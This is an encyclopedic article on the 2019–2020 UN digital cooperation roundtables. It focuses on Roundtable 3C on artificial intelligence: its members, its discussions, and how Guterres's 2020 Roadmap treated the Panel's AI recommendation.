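# The UN Digital Cooperation Roundtables of 2019–2020 and Roundtable 3C on Artificial Intelligence

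## From the 2019 panel report to eight roundtables

The UN digital cooperation roundtables were eight online discussion groups in which governments, companies, civil society organisations and UN bodies considered how to carry out recommendations on digital technology. The recommendations came from a panel of experts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had convened in 2018. The groups began meeting in December 2019 and sent their advice to Guterres for use in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, the plan of action he presented on 11 June 2020. One group, Roundtable 3C, dealt with artificial intelligence (AI).

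### The Panel and its report

Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the Panel) in July 2018. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates, the American philanthropist, and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The other 18 members included serving ministers from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, the economist Jean Tirole, the chief executive of Oxfam GB, and Vinton Cerf of Google, who co-designed the internet's core protocols. According to the UN's *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page, all of them served in a personal capacity, so the ministers' signatures did not commit their governments. The Panel could make recommendations but had no power to make rules. Under its *Terms of Reference*, it was to contribute independently to public debate and support member states in their own consultations.

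The members met in person three times, in New York in September 2018, Geneva in January 2019 and Helsinki in April 2019. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, a page from a digital policy observatory, also lists their visits to Silicon Valley, China, India, Kenya, Belgium and Israel, monthly online town halls, and regional discussions in Africa and Latin America. A public call for contributions in October 2018 drew over 100 submissions.

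The Panel submitted its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, to Guterres on 10 June 2019. It started from the view that too many institutions already dealt with digital cooperation. The UN had counted 680 separate mechanisms in 2014, and the Panel put the number at over a thousand in 2019. The Panel thought many of them worked well on technical matters but struggled to keep up with the social and ethical effects of the technology. Its members accepted that only governments can make laws, but they wanted companies, academics, technologists and civil society to help shape norms and standards. The UN calls this a "multi-stakeholder" approach, as distinct from a "multilateral" one, which is between governments.

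The Panel sorted its recommendations into five groups:

- an inclusive digital economy and society
- human and institutional capacity
- human rights and human agency
- trust, security and stability
- global digital cooperation

The panel's members acknowledged that some recommendations lacked unanimous support, but endorsed the report as a whole "in the spirit of promoting digital cooperation".

### Recommendation 3C

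The Panel's recommendation on AI is in the third group, along with two on human rights. It is four sentences long and contains several separate demands.

The first concerns design. The Panel wanted "autonomous intelligent systems", meaning systems that reach decisions without a person settling each one, to be designed so that people can explain those decisions. It addressed this demand to designers, making explanation a condition of building the system rather than something to attempt after a complaint. If a bank's software turns down a loan, for example, someone should be able to tell the applicant which facts counted against the application. This is difficult because many AI systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and even the developer may not know the reasons for a given output.

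The Panel also called for human accountability. It wrote that legal systems assume a decision can be traced to a person, and that autonomous systems could let people escape responsibility for what their technology does. It said legal liability might fall on those who developed the technology, those who chose its training data, or those who decided to use it in a given situation, but it did not choose among them. In the body of the report, the Panel went further than in Recommendation 3C, urging extreme caution where such systems affect people's rights or their social and economic opportunities. It also wanted individuals to have a meaningful chance to appeal, which 3C does not mention.

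The Panel also wanted audits and certification schemes to check whether AI systems comply with "engineering and ethical standards". An audit examines a particular system against a standard. For the loan software, an auditor might inspect the training data, run test applications through the system, compare error rates between men and women, and report any shortfall to the company or a regulator. In a certification scheme, a recognised body certifies systems that pass such an examination and can later withdraw the certificate. Buyers and the public can then rely on the certificate without repeating the tests. Audits and certification both require a standard precise enough to test against, such as a maximum gap in error rates rather than a general instruction to "be fair". The Panel wanted governments and other stakeholders to develop the standards together, but in 3C it named no auditor, certifying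 body or penalty for failure.

The shortest and most absolute demand is that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." The Panel was thinking mainly of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select targets and kill without a human decision. Guterres had already called for a ban on such machines, and the Panel supported the call. Read literally, the demand would also cover a medical system that decided on its own which patient received a ventilator.

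The Panel ended 3C by asking for further cooperation on how to apply these standards, and principles such as transparency and non-bias, "in different social settings", in effect leaving the details to whoever took up the recommendation next.

### What respondents made of it

EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, ran its own consultation on the report, and Carvell (2019) summarised the results. European stakeholders strongly supported the attention to AI and the idea of global ethical guidelines. Several were wary of audits and certification. National governments, the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 were working on AI strategies or principles at the time, and these respondents did not want more detailed UN proposals to pre-empt the results. They asked for more time, and wanted any later solution to be based on aligning the principles those bodies had agreed.

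The objection has some merit, since an auditor needs a settled standard and in 2019 several sets of principles were still changing. But waiting for the existing forums to finish meant leaving the work to bodies of which most developing countries were not members.

That imbalance was a theme of the replies sent directly to the UN. In its feedback summary, the follow-up team of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation reported that respondents generally agreed on ethical and human-centred AI but also had more specific concerns. Some pointed out that the people shaping the debate on regulation were mostly in rich countries with plentiful data, although the Global South had the most to gain and to lose. Others warned of "ethics dumping", in which developers shift the risks of testing a system onto vulnerable groups or poorer countries. The summary also included a suggestion to begin exploratory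 talks on intellectual property and AI.

The replies took a softer position on weapons than the Panel did, one that a state could accept while still rejecting a ban. The team recorded a desire for "some degree of human involvement in the use of force", and proposals for guiding principles and for safeguards against unintended escalation.

Audits and certification do not appear in the team's notes on 3C, which it described as non-exhaustive. The team described trust and security (Recommendation 4) and the architecture of digital cooperation (5A/B), but not AI, as the most contested subjects. Larger countries were resisting political commitments in those two areas.

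### From replies to roundtables

The Office of the Special Adviser, headed by UN Under-Secretary-General Fabrizio Hochschild, ran the follow-up. Hochschild was also preparing the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. The office began by writing to stakeholders to ask how they wanted to take the recommendations forward, and by briefing groups of member states.

UN documents differ on the size of this exercise. The feedback summary, written before the Internet Governance Forum met in Berlin in November 2019, reports emails to over 400 stakeholders and written feedback from more than 80 entities. In the UN's *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), Guterres wrote that the member states and over 300 entities and organisations were contacted, and that more than 100 replied. The UN's page on the Panel also gives "more than 100" replies and includes member states among them. The two reply figures are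 compatible if further answers arrived after the team wrote its summary. The 193 member states plus 300 organisations make nearly 500, so the contact figures may rest on different ways of counting.

Many of those who replied also volunteered to lead or join discussions. The UN chose "champions" from these volunteers to lead and coordinate each group, based on experience, previous engagement with the Panel, and diversity of geography and stakeholder type. The engagement criterion favoured organisations already close to the process, and organisations that had not volunteered could not be chosen. Other participants became "key constituents", who contributed expertise without leading. The follow-up team planned for each group to have three champions, including one from the UN, and 10 to 20 key constituents from different regions.

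The champions and the key constituents both included governments and non-governmental organisations. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, co-championed the human rights group, and the government of Switzerland was a key constituent in the group on architecture. Digital Watch oversimplifies when it describes the champions as national governments and the key constituents as industry, civil society and others.

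The Panel's report contains 11 numbered or lettered recommendations, and the UN distributed them among eight roundtables. AI had a group to itself.

| Roundtable | Subject | What the Panel had proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Global connectivity | Affordable access to digital networks for every adult by 2030 |
| 1B | Digital public goods | A platform for sharing such goods, for example open-source software and open data |
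| 1C/D | Digital inclusion and data | Policies to include women and marginalised groups, with agreed measures of progress |
| 2 | Digital help desks | Regional and global desks to help governments and others understand digital issues |
| 3A/B | Digital human rights | A UN-wide review of how human rights law applies to new technology; action by social media companies on violations |
| 3C | Artificial intelligence | Explainable decisions, human accountability, audits and certification, no machine decisions on life and death |
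| 4 | Digital trust and security | A Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security |
| 5A/B | Digital cooperation architecture | A consultation on new global mechanisms, and a flexible multi-stakeholder approach to regulation |

The team set three goals for the first online meetings in December 2019. Each group was to agree on a realistic outcome by the autumn 2020 General Assembly session, set milestones and indicators for the year, and identify missing stakeholders. The results would inform the Roadmap.

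The timetable was tighter than those goals suggest. The Internet Governance Forum's *Consultation on the follow-up on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel* (2020) records that, at a meeting in Geneva on 14 January 2020, a member of Hochschild's team said the office expected to complete the Roadmap by April. The official said the Roadmap would include the outcomes of two consultations, one on trust and security and the other on digital cooperation. Talks on the other recommendations, including AI, would continue "as and when stakeholders feel they are needed".

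Guterres's Roadmap covered every recommendation. He called the groups' contributions "invaluable advice" and wrote that his office had considered them carefully in preparing the main sections. The groups were advisers, so Guterres was free to accept or reject their proposals. His acknowledgement is too general for a reader to trace a proposal to a particular group.

### Two roundtables compared: human rights and architecture

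Roundtable 3A/B, on human rights, first met on 12 December 2019, and Roundtable 5A/B, on architecture, first met a week later. The two groups used the same format but started from very different positions.

The human rights group inherited a fairly concrete task from the Panel, which in 3A had urged Guterres to order a review, across UN agencies, of how existing human rights agreements apply to digital technology. Discussion of the review was under way before the roundtable existed. The programme for the UN's *Governance of Data, AI and Human Rights* (2019), a three-day event in Geneva, includes a two-hour consultation on 3A on 15 November. Respondents to the UN had welcomed the review and proposed specific products, such as a catalogue of states' legal obligations online or "digital annexes" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The main reservation, which Carvell found among many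 European respondents, was that a new initiative would overlap with the work of the UN's human rights office. This was more a reason to give the review to an existing body than to abandon it.

In its *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact Thematic Deep Dives* (2023), Access Now, one of the group's leaders, said it was "proud of the outputs" and mentioned the human rights office in connection with them. Access Now was assessing its own work, three years later.

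Roundtable 5A/B had a choice to make before it could produce anything. The Panel had sketched three possible systems for global digital cooperation, without agreeing on their shape or functions:

- "IGF Plus", a stronger version of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual multi-stakeholder meeting on internet policy
- a distributed arrangement of networks, each working on particular issues
- a "digital commons" model, which drew on the way countries treat shared domains such as space and the sea

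The champions were the governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, with the Office of the Special Adviser as the UN lead. At the January meeting they described plans for more consultation through regular calls, a dedicated website and workshops at international events in cities including Accra and Austin, leading to a paper of options for Guterres. Some participants noted that eight months of discussion had already taken place, at EuroDIG and elsewhere, and advised the champions to publish and use the records. Most participants preferred to build on existing arrangements such as the Forum, as had the Europeans whom EuroDIG consulted.

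*Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), by the Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, arrived late for its original purpose. It was still a draft on 20 July, and according to EuroDIG, Guterres received it on 3 September, almost three months after he had presented the Roadmap.

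## Roundtable 3C: its champions, members and discussion

Roundtable 3C held its first session online on 16 December 2019, between the opening meetings of the human rights and architecture groups. The UN's note of that session is the main public record of what the group discussed. Two participants, the Future of Life Institute and ICT4Peace, also published short accounts of their part in the work.

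### The champions

In its note, the UN listed five champions: the governments of Finland and France, the Future of Life Institute, UN Global Pulse and the Office of the Special Adviser. That was two more than the follow-up team had planned for each group.

Finland had concentrated on teaching the public about AI. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor launched a free online course called Elements of AI in 2018, and in December 2019 the government offered to pay for versions in every official EU language.

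In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money for France's national AI strategy. That December, France and Canada announced a panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. By the time Roundtable 3C met, the two countries were turning the panel into the Global Partnership on AI, an association of governments with expert working groups. Canada was a key constituent in the roundtable, so both countries were advising the UN while they set up the Partnership.

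The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. On its *United Nations* page, it describes itself as the "civil society co-champion" of the AI work. It had already taken positions on much of Recommendation 3C. One of its 23 Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up around a 2017 conference in California, was that any autonomous system involved in a court's decisions should give an explanation that a competent human authority could audit. It had also campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015.

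UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's initiative for using new kinds of data in development and humanitarian work, was the only champion that had built AI tools for use in poorer countries. Its Kampala laboratory, for instance, developed software that turned Ugandan radio talk shows into searchable text, so analysts could look for early reports of disease or failing public services.

As a champion, the Office of the Special Adviser helped write advice that its own staff would then consider for the Roadmap.

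UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is missing from the UN's list, but two later sources count it as a champion. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) records that the chair, Guy Ryder of the International Labour Organization, referred to UNESCO as "a Co-Champion of Recommendation 3C" at a meeting of UN agencies on 29 July 2020. The Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, an undated page from before September 2024, lists UNESCO with the five champions in the UN's note.

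UNESCO may have joined after the first session. In November 2019 its member states asked it to prepare a global recommendation on the ethics of AI, which gave it a claim to a place, but the few weeks before the session may have been too short to arrange one. The same mandate would also have made UNESCO a natural choice from the start, so it may have been involved already and the UN left it off the list. Ryder's remark shows only that it had the role by July 2020, after Guterres presented the Roadmap.

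Three of the six champions, UNESCO, Global Pulse and the Special Adviser's office, belonged to the UN system. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, all three were also in a drafting group of 12 UN entities, led by UNESCO, that prepared a joint comment on UNESCO's ethics text. The other champions were two European governments and an American organisation, so no government or independent organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America led the roundtable group.

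### The key constituents

The key constituents included three companies, two governments, two civil society organisations, a research institute and a professional association.

| Key constituent | Type | Based in | Background at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Company | United Kingdom | AI research laboratory, known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo |
| Element AI | Company | Canada | Sold AI software to businesses |
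| Arm | Company | United Kingdom | Designed the processors used in most smartphones |
| IEEE | Professional association of engineers | United States | Was writing technical standards on the ethics of autonomous systems |
| Article 19 | Civil society | United Kingdom | Campaigned for freedom of expression, including online |
| ICT4Peace | Civil society | Switzerland | Worked on technology, peace and security |
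| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research institute | China | Issued the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 |
| Canada | Government | Canada | Had rules for automated decisions by federal departments |
| Ghana | Government | Ghana | Hosted Google's first AI research centre in Africa |

These nine had a good deal of experience with the practical side of Recommendation 3C. IEEE had started a programme in 2018 to develop certification criteria for transparency, accountability and bias, so it was already trying to write the kind of testable standard the Panel had asked for.

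Canada had gone further by applying its rules to real decisions. Under a directive that took effect in April 2019, a federal department had to assess an automated decision system before using it and assign it one of four levels based on its possible effect on people's rights, health or economic interests. Higher levels carried more duties. At the lowest, a department could let the software decide alone and publish a general explanation of how it worked. At all higher levels, it also had to explain a refusal to the person affected, and at the two highest, a person had to make the final decision. The directive covered only the federal government's own systems, but it showed that a state could require explanations and human responsibility through administrative rules without settling every question about how AI works.

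Companies that built or supplied AI were also well represented. This helped because engineers at DeepMind would know better than most diplomats what an audit could reveal about a learning system. But it also meant that firms with a commercial interest in light rules helped advise on audits of their own products. Article 19 could speak for people whose speech or privacy an automated system might affect, but the nine included no trade union, consumer group, or association of patients or welfare claimants to represent the people most likely to receive an automated decision.

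The geographical balance was poor, with seven of the nine coming from Europe or North America. Ghana was the only African participant among them, and none came from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. The Beijing Academy's presence mattered because China was one of the two leading AI powers and was outside several of the forums that were writing principles. A few months earlier, respondents to the UN had complained about the same concentration in rich countries. The group was larger than these nine, so its full membership may have been somewhat more balanced.

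### The session of 16 December 2019

The participants wanted researchers to measure progress in AI regularly, using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score different systems, so that they can compare results between systems or from year to year. Regular measurement would have helped governments that had no AI laboratories and otherwise depended on companies' announcements to learn what the technology could do.

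Measuring AI progress was difficult because benchmarks quickly became outdated. Researchers introduced GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, in 2018. By the following summer, the best systems had surpassed its human baseline, and its designers had to release a harder version. A UN measurement exercise would also have needed to keep updating its tests. To serve Recommendation 3C, it would have needed different kinds of tests as well, since a high score for language understanding is no evidence that a system treats applicants fairly.

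The group also discussed experience with transparency and auditing as AI systems become more general. A narrow system is comparatively simple to audit. Software that approves loans, for example, has one task, so an auditor can list the possible errors and count them. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a program trained only to predict the next word in a text, which could also summarise articles, answer questions and attempt translations. An auditor cannot test every use of such a system, because customers will find uses that the developer never considered. The audit then has to cover either the general system, without a particular use in mind, or each product built on it. The second option multiplies the work and moves much of the responsibility from the developer to the customer. The Panel had demanded audits as if it were clear what should be audited, and the participants had noticed this gap.

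The roundtable also discussed how AI could benefit underserved groups. This shifted the discussion from restraint, the main concern of Recommendation 3C, to access, and the two can conflict. A clinic without a doctor may gain a great deal from an imperfect diagnostic program, and an expensive certification scheme could prevent the clinic from using it. But the clinic's patients are also the least able to complain if the program is wrong. Replies to the UN raised this concern when they warned of "ethics dumping".

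Participants favoured using existing AI meetings over creating new ones. The UN already had a large one, the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva, organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), its agency for communications technology. ITU was also responsible for a UN-wide plan, endorsed in 2019, to help countries develop their ability to use AI. In July 2020, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recorded that ITU was coordinating the plan through the bodies that supported the summit, still mapping the UN's existing AI projects to find gaps, and preparing a third compendium of them. The UN's need to catalogue its own AI work gave the roundtable good reason not to add another annual conference.

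The group also discussed work based on human rights. A company can adopt an ethical principle, interpret it as it likes and drop it later, but human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and a person whose rights a state has violated can often take the case to a court or a UN committee. The weakness of this approach is that companies, rather than states, build most AI. UN agencies were still discussing this problem in July 2020, when members of the committee that Ryder chaired suggested applying "due diligence" to firms, which would mean looking for and preventing harm to people's rights, including by assessing a system before it goes into use.

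Finally, the participants preferred a single approach open to every country over separate rules for different blocs. This preference partly conflicted with the wish to rely on existing meetings. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had adopted AI principles in May 2019, with 42 governments signing up, and the G20 had drawn on them a month later. Because both processes were well advanced, a universal approach meant either bringing other countries into discussions that had started without them or repeating some of the work at the UN.

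The group decided to propose working groups to take these subjects further. This was sensible, since designing benchmarks and applying human rights law require different specialists. However, no public record shows that any of the working groups met.

### ICT4Peace's position

ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, was a key constituent in the AI group and also contributed to the groups on human rights and on trust and security. It had sent recommendations to the Panel before the roundtables existed. Its account is the most detailed public record of what any key constituent wanted from the UN on AI.

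Daniel Stauffacher, the founder of ICT4Peace, argued that the existing guidelines from companies, universities, civil society and governments were enough to start building a global system of AI governance. He pointed to three surveys that had collected and compared them. ICT4Peace did not make clear whether he said this at the roundtable or at a workshop in Zurich on the same subject. One of the surveys appeared in January 2020, so the foundation wrote its account after the December session.

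The surveys support him only in part. In one of them, Anna Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich compared 84 sets of guidelines and found that most referred to transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But no principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what each principle meant and how to carry it out. Most came from rich countries, and few from Africa or Latin America. A global system built from them would have saved years of drafting but kept the regional imbalance the roundtable hoped to correct.

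Stauffacher also recommended studying cases where countries had agreed on "smart regulations" in other fields, and referred to an August 2019 report by a Swiss government expert group. His recommendation was closer to the European respondents' wish to align existing principles than to the Panel's call for audits and certificates.

In its earlier contribution to the Panel, ICT4Peace had been much more ambitious. It wanted the UN to become "an anchor of ethics in an AI world" and asked what the UN could do to oversee algorithms on ethical grounds. It proposed a UN body for technology and AI that would set principles for responsible research and coordinate their implementation. The body would also discuss how AI, biotechnology, 5G mobile networks and molecular nanotechnology (building materials and devices molecule by molecule) affect peace and security. This was a very wide remit for one institution,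 and states that were resisting commitments on digital security alone were unlikely to accept such a body.

ICT4Peace's proposals on weapons were more practical because the foundation assigned each one to an existing forum. Governments were already discussing lethal autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. ICT4Peace wanted that group to discuss autonomous cyber weapons too. It suggested that the UN Human Rights Council deal with autonomous weapons used by police, which a treaty on warfare may not cover. It also warned against letting a focus on weapons draw attention away from the threats that AI poses to society in peacetime.

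Its other recommendations included a debate on property rights in AI source code, similar to the suggestion on intellectual property in the UN's feedback summary. It also recommended giving civil society, in which it included companies and academics, a larger part in discussions of human control and responsibility.

### The champions' recommendation of an advisory body

According to the Future of Life Institute, the six champions together recommended that the UN create a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation. It would have three purposes:

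- to build capacity around the world to develop and use AI
- to address the lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions
- to harness AI in support of the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health, education and other subjects that UN member states set for 2030

The three purposes include none of the Panel's demands in Recommendation 3C. The advisory body could have discussed them all, but its stated work was to spread the benefits of AI and widen participation. This was closer to the December discussion of underserved groups and universality than to the discussion of benchmarks, audit and rights.

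The absence of weapons is the most striking change, given the Future of Life Institute's work on the subject. The most likely reasons are that governments were already negotiating on weapons elsewhere and that the champions disagreed. The Institute wanted a ban, whereas France did not support a treaty ban and had joined Germany in 2017 in proposing a non-binding political declaration. All six champions could agree on capacity and inclusion.

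The second purpose met a real need. When France, Canada and their partners launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, its 15 founding members did not include China or any African country. A UN body could include members from any country. The first purpose was harder to justify, because ITU was already leading the UN's plan on AI capacity, and the Institute did not explain how the new body would divide the work with it.

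The champions' proposal was also much more modest than ICT4Peace's. The foundation's body would have set principles and coordinated their implementation, while the champions' body would only advise. An advisory body was easier for governments to accept, but it could not make a company open its systems to an auditor.

The Future of Life Institute did not date the recommendation or say whether the key constituents had endorsed it. It was writing after Guterres had announced such a body in the Roadmap, so his wording may have influenced its summary. No notes from sessions after the December meeting, and no working group papers, have been published that would show how the group arrived at the recommendation, who first suggested the body, or what alternatives the group considered.

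## What the June 2020 Roadmap said about AI

The Roadmap (A/74/821) is a report by the Secretary-General to the UN General Assembly. It is dated 29 May 2020, and Guterres presented it publicly on 11 June. Such reports do not bind states. The Assembly can debate a report, take note of it or adopt a resolution based on it, but most Assembly resolutions are also only recommendations to governments. Guterres could commit himself and his Secretariat to act, but could only call on governments and companies to do the same. The UN therefore describes the contents as "recommended actions".

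Guterres covered eight areas: internet connectivity, digital public goods, digital inclusion, capacity-building, human rights, AI, trust and security, and the architecture of digital cooperation. He assessed the situation in each, then used a closing chapter to list the actions he envisaged. His assessment of AI is in paragraphs 53 to 57 and his proposed action is in paragraphs 88 and 89. The sections on public goods and human rights also discuss AI briefly. An illustrated edition, the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020), has the same text on AI without paragraph numbers, and includes an annex listing the members of every roundtable.

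### Benefits and dangers

In paragraph 53 Guterres gave navigation, content recommendations and genome research as examples of how widely people used AI. He wrote that AI would add nearly $4 trillion in value to global markets by 2022. The figure came from an April 2018 forecast by Gartner, a market research company. He added that the COVID-19 pandemic might create new openings for automation, but did not discuss the workers automation might replace.

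His more specific hopes are in paragraph 22, on digital public goods. He recalled that shared public data had helped to contain Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and 2015. He argued that AI and large data sets could help to detect new outbreaks, counter xenophobia and disinformation, and measure how a crisis affected vulnerable people. Copyright and proprietary systems often kept such tools out of reach, so in paragraph 78 he asked governments, companies and UN bodies to promote open AI models, which others can use and adapt. The models had to comply with privacy law and "do no harm". That condition is difficult to enforce because developers can't control how a model is used once they have released it for anyone to download.

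In paragraph 54, Guterres gave two examples of AI's dangers. He wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "may be able" to make life-and-death decisions without human intervention, and that people had already used deepfakes (synthetic images, video or sound that imitate real people) to influence public opinion.

### AI and human rights

Guterres described the harms to individuals in most detail in paragraph 49, on surveillance. He accepted that surveillance technology could help the police if they used it in accordance with human rights law. But he cited reports that facial recognition could lead to arbitrary arrests, violate the right to peaceful protest and misidentify members of some minorities. One of his sources was a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified less than 1%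 of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

The Secretary-General wanted laws and safeguards against unlawful or unnecessary surveillance, including by states (paragraph 50). He did not ask for a ban or moratorium on facial recognition. In paragraph 57 he repeated a line from his call to action for human rights, issued earlier in 2020, that advances in AI must not erode human rights, deepen inequality or worsen discrimination.

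The closing chapter contains three measures on rights and new technology, none of them limited to AI. The UN human rights office would write guidance for the whole UN system on human rights due diligence and impact assessments (paragraph 86). The other two measures depended on member states and companies. Guterres asked member states to put human rights at the centre of their technology laws, and company leaders to take "company-specific actions" to protect privacy and other rights (paragraph 87).

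### Gaps in international cooperation

In paragraph 55 Guterres wrote that, despite great interest in AI, there was "a gap in international coordination, collaboration and governance". As evidence of the interest, he wrote that the Panel's recommendation on AI had drawn "hundreds of responses". This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, where he wrote that more than 100 states and organisations had replied to the entire Panel report. In paragraph 55 he may have been counting separate comments rather than respondents.

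Paragraph 56 divides the gap into problems of representation, coordination and capacity. On representation, Guterres wrote that developing countries were absent from most of the prominent forums on AI, or had too small a part in them, although they stood to gain a great deal from the technology. In a footnote he gave four examples of existing initiatives:

- the Global Partnership on AI, led by "mainly like-minded" states
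- the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which supports governments' own efforts
- IEEE's work on technical standards for the ethics of autonomous systems
- the Partnership on AI, where its founding companies meet civil society groups

All four forums had a link to Roundtable 3C. The annex lists the OECD, IEEE and the Partnership on AI as key constituents, and France and Canada were setting up the Global Partnership. Guterres was therefore taking advice on inclusion partly from the organisers of the forums he wanted to supplement.

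He cited UNESCO's work on the ethics of AI as an example of how the UN could include more countries. UNESCO's expert group had published its first draft in May 2020. In July, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination reported that a second was due by September, for possible adoption by member states in 2021. Developing countries would have a say in the result, but the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

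On coordination, Guterres counted over 160 sets of principles on AI ethics and governance, with no common platform for them. His point was that a government outside the existing groups could not easily make sense of them all. He gave no source for the number, which is nearly twice the 84 that Jobin and her colleagues had compared. Such counts depend heavily on what the compiler includes.

The Secretary-General wrote that governments needed more expertise to oversee AI at home and to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals. He acknowledged that the AI for Good summit was intended to help, but thought countries would miss opportunities without a more systematic effort.

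### Autonomous weapons

In the main text, Guterres quoted only one of the Panel's demands on AI, the one on life-and-death decisions. He wrote in paragraph 55 that it matched his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He then noted that governments were discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and proposed nothing further. The closing chapter does not mention them.

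Leaving the subject to the convention avoided a duplicate negotiation, but progress there was slow. Its parties had adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, as Lehmann noted in *Draft Chair’s Summary of Multisector Expert Discussion* (2020), but these fall well short of a ban. The parties work by consensus, so a few reluctant states can hold up a treaty. Their expert group was still meeting on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations' record, *6th Meeting* (2026).

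Guterres did not discuss other military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence for officers who then decide whether to attack. This omission was usual in 2020. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, international policy discussions of military AI had historically focused on autonomous weapons, and policymakers have given increasing attention to the broader subject since 2023.

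### The proposed advisory body

Guterres's main response to the gaps was a new institution. In paragraph 88 he wrote that he intended to establish a "multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation", on these terms:

- **Purpose:** to address inclusion, coordination and "capacity-building for Member States", which correspond to the problems in paragraph 56
- **Members:** member states, relevant UN entities, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups
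- **Whom it would advise:** the Secretary-General and "the international community"
- **Subject of its guidance:** AI that is trustworthy, based on human rights, safe and sustainable, and that promotes peace

Under paragraph 89, the body could also serve as a forum for sharing good practice and exchanging views on "standardization and compliance efforts", and could publicise the work of other UN entities. It was to take existing mandates and institutions into account, so it would not replace ITU or UNESCO.

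Guterres gave the body no power to set standards, obtain information from companies or require anyone to respond to its advice. He left nearly all the practical questions open, including its size and budget, how he would select the members and when it would start work. He was more precise about some other plans in the same chapter. For example, he would appoint a technology envoy in 2021, and ITU and the UN Development Programme would lead a new facility for digital capacity.

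Choosing members would have been especially awkward. A body with all 193 member states would be too large to draft advice, while a smaller one would need a selection method that did not repeat the imbalance Guterres had criticised. Government delegates also speak on instructions, unlike most academics. The body might discuss standards, but the list of members does not mention the engineers' associations and standards organisations that write many of them.

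Its relation to other UN work was also unsettled. On 29 July 2020, seven weeks after the launch, a committee of UN agencies discussed forming a separate working group on the ethics of AI, possibly led by UNESCO. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, members disagreed on whether the group should cover only ethics, AI more generally, or other technologies such as biotechnology as well. They also stressed the need to avoid duplication.

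The membership terms soon became looser. An undated description on ITU's AI for Good website, written when the technology envoy's office was coordinating the proposal, replaces the list of members with "a diverse group of relevant entities", so it no longer explicitly promises governments seats. The UN formed the Advisory Body in October 2023. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) says its members took part in a personal capacity, but still traces the body's origin to the Roadmap.

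### Comparison with Recommendation 3C

Guterres reproduced Recommendation 3C in full in a footnote and called its issues "important areas on which to engage", but he gave its individual demands much less attention.

| Demand in Recommendation 3C | Treatment in the Roadmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable decisions | Only in the footnote; the main text refers to "trustworthy" AI (para. 88) | Left out |
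| Human accountability | National oversight of AI (56(c)); human rights due diligence and legislation (86–87) | Changed |
| Audits and certification | The advisory body could host an exchange of views on standards and compliance (89) | Reduced to discussion |
| No machine decisions on life and death | Endorsed, with a call to ban lethal autonomous weapons (55), but no new action | Kept as a position |
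| Cooperation on applying standards and principles | The advisory body as a forum (88–89) | Kept, with a proposed institution |

The loss of explanation is easiest to see in paragraph 49, where Guterres gave the refusal of a loan as an example of discrimination by biased technology. An explanation would help a rejected applicant find out whether bias was the reason. Guterres condemned the discrimination but did not discuss how to detect it.

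The Panel had wanted accountability in the sense that a decision could be traced to a responsible person. Due diligence may prevent some injuries, but it does not establish who is liable for the rest. The guidance in paragraph 86 was also for UN bodies, which make few of the decisions that worried the Panel.

The change to audits was the largest, because the members of a forum can exchange views without examining any system. Guterres did not explain the change, but he had at least two reasons to be cautious. European respondents had been wary of detailed UN proposals on audits, and participants in Roundtable 3C had discussed how hard it was to audit general-purpose systems.

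### Comparison with the champions' proposal

The Roadmap is closer to what the Future of Life Institute later reported as the champions' proposal. Both include an advisory body with the same name. The champions' wish to correct the lack of representation appears in paragraph 56(a) and again, as "inclusion", in paragraph 88. Their aim of building capacity also appears, but Guterres focused on governments' ability to oversee AI, while the champions wanted capacity to develop and use it. He mentioned the Sustainable Development Goals in his assessment but not in the advisory body's terms. Coordination, one of the body's three tasks in the Roadmap, is not on the champions' list.

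The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated one-page summary of the Roadmap, is a much closer match. It lists the champions' three purposes in the same order and almost exactly the same words as the Institute's account, so the two texts must have a common source or one was copied from the other.

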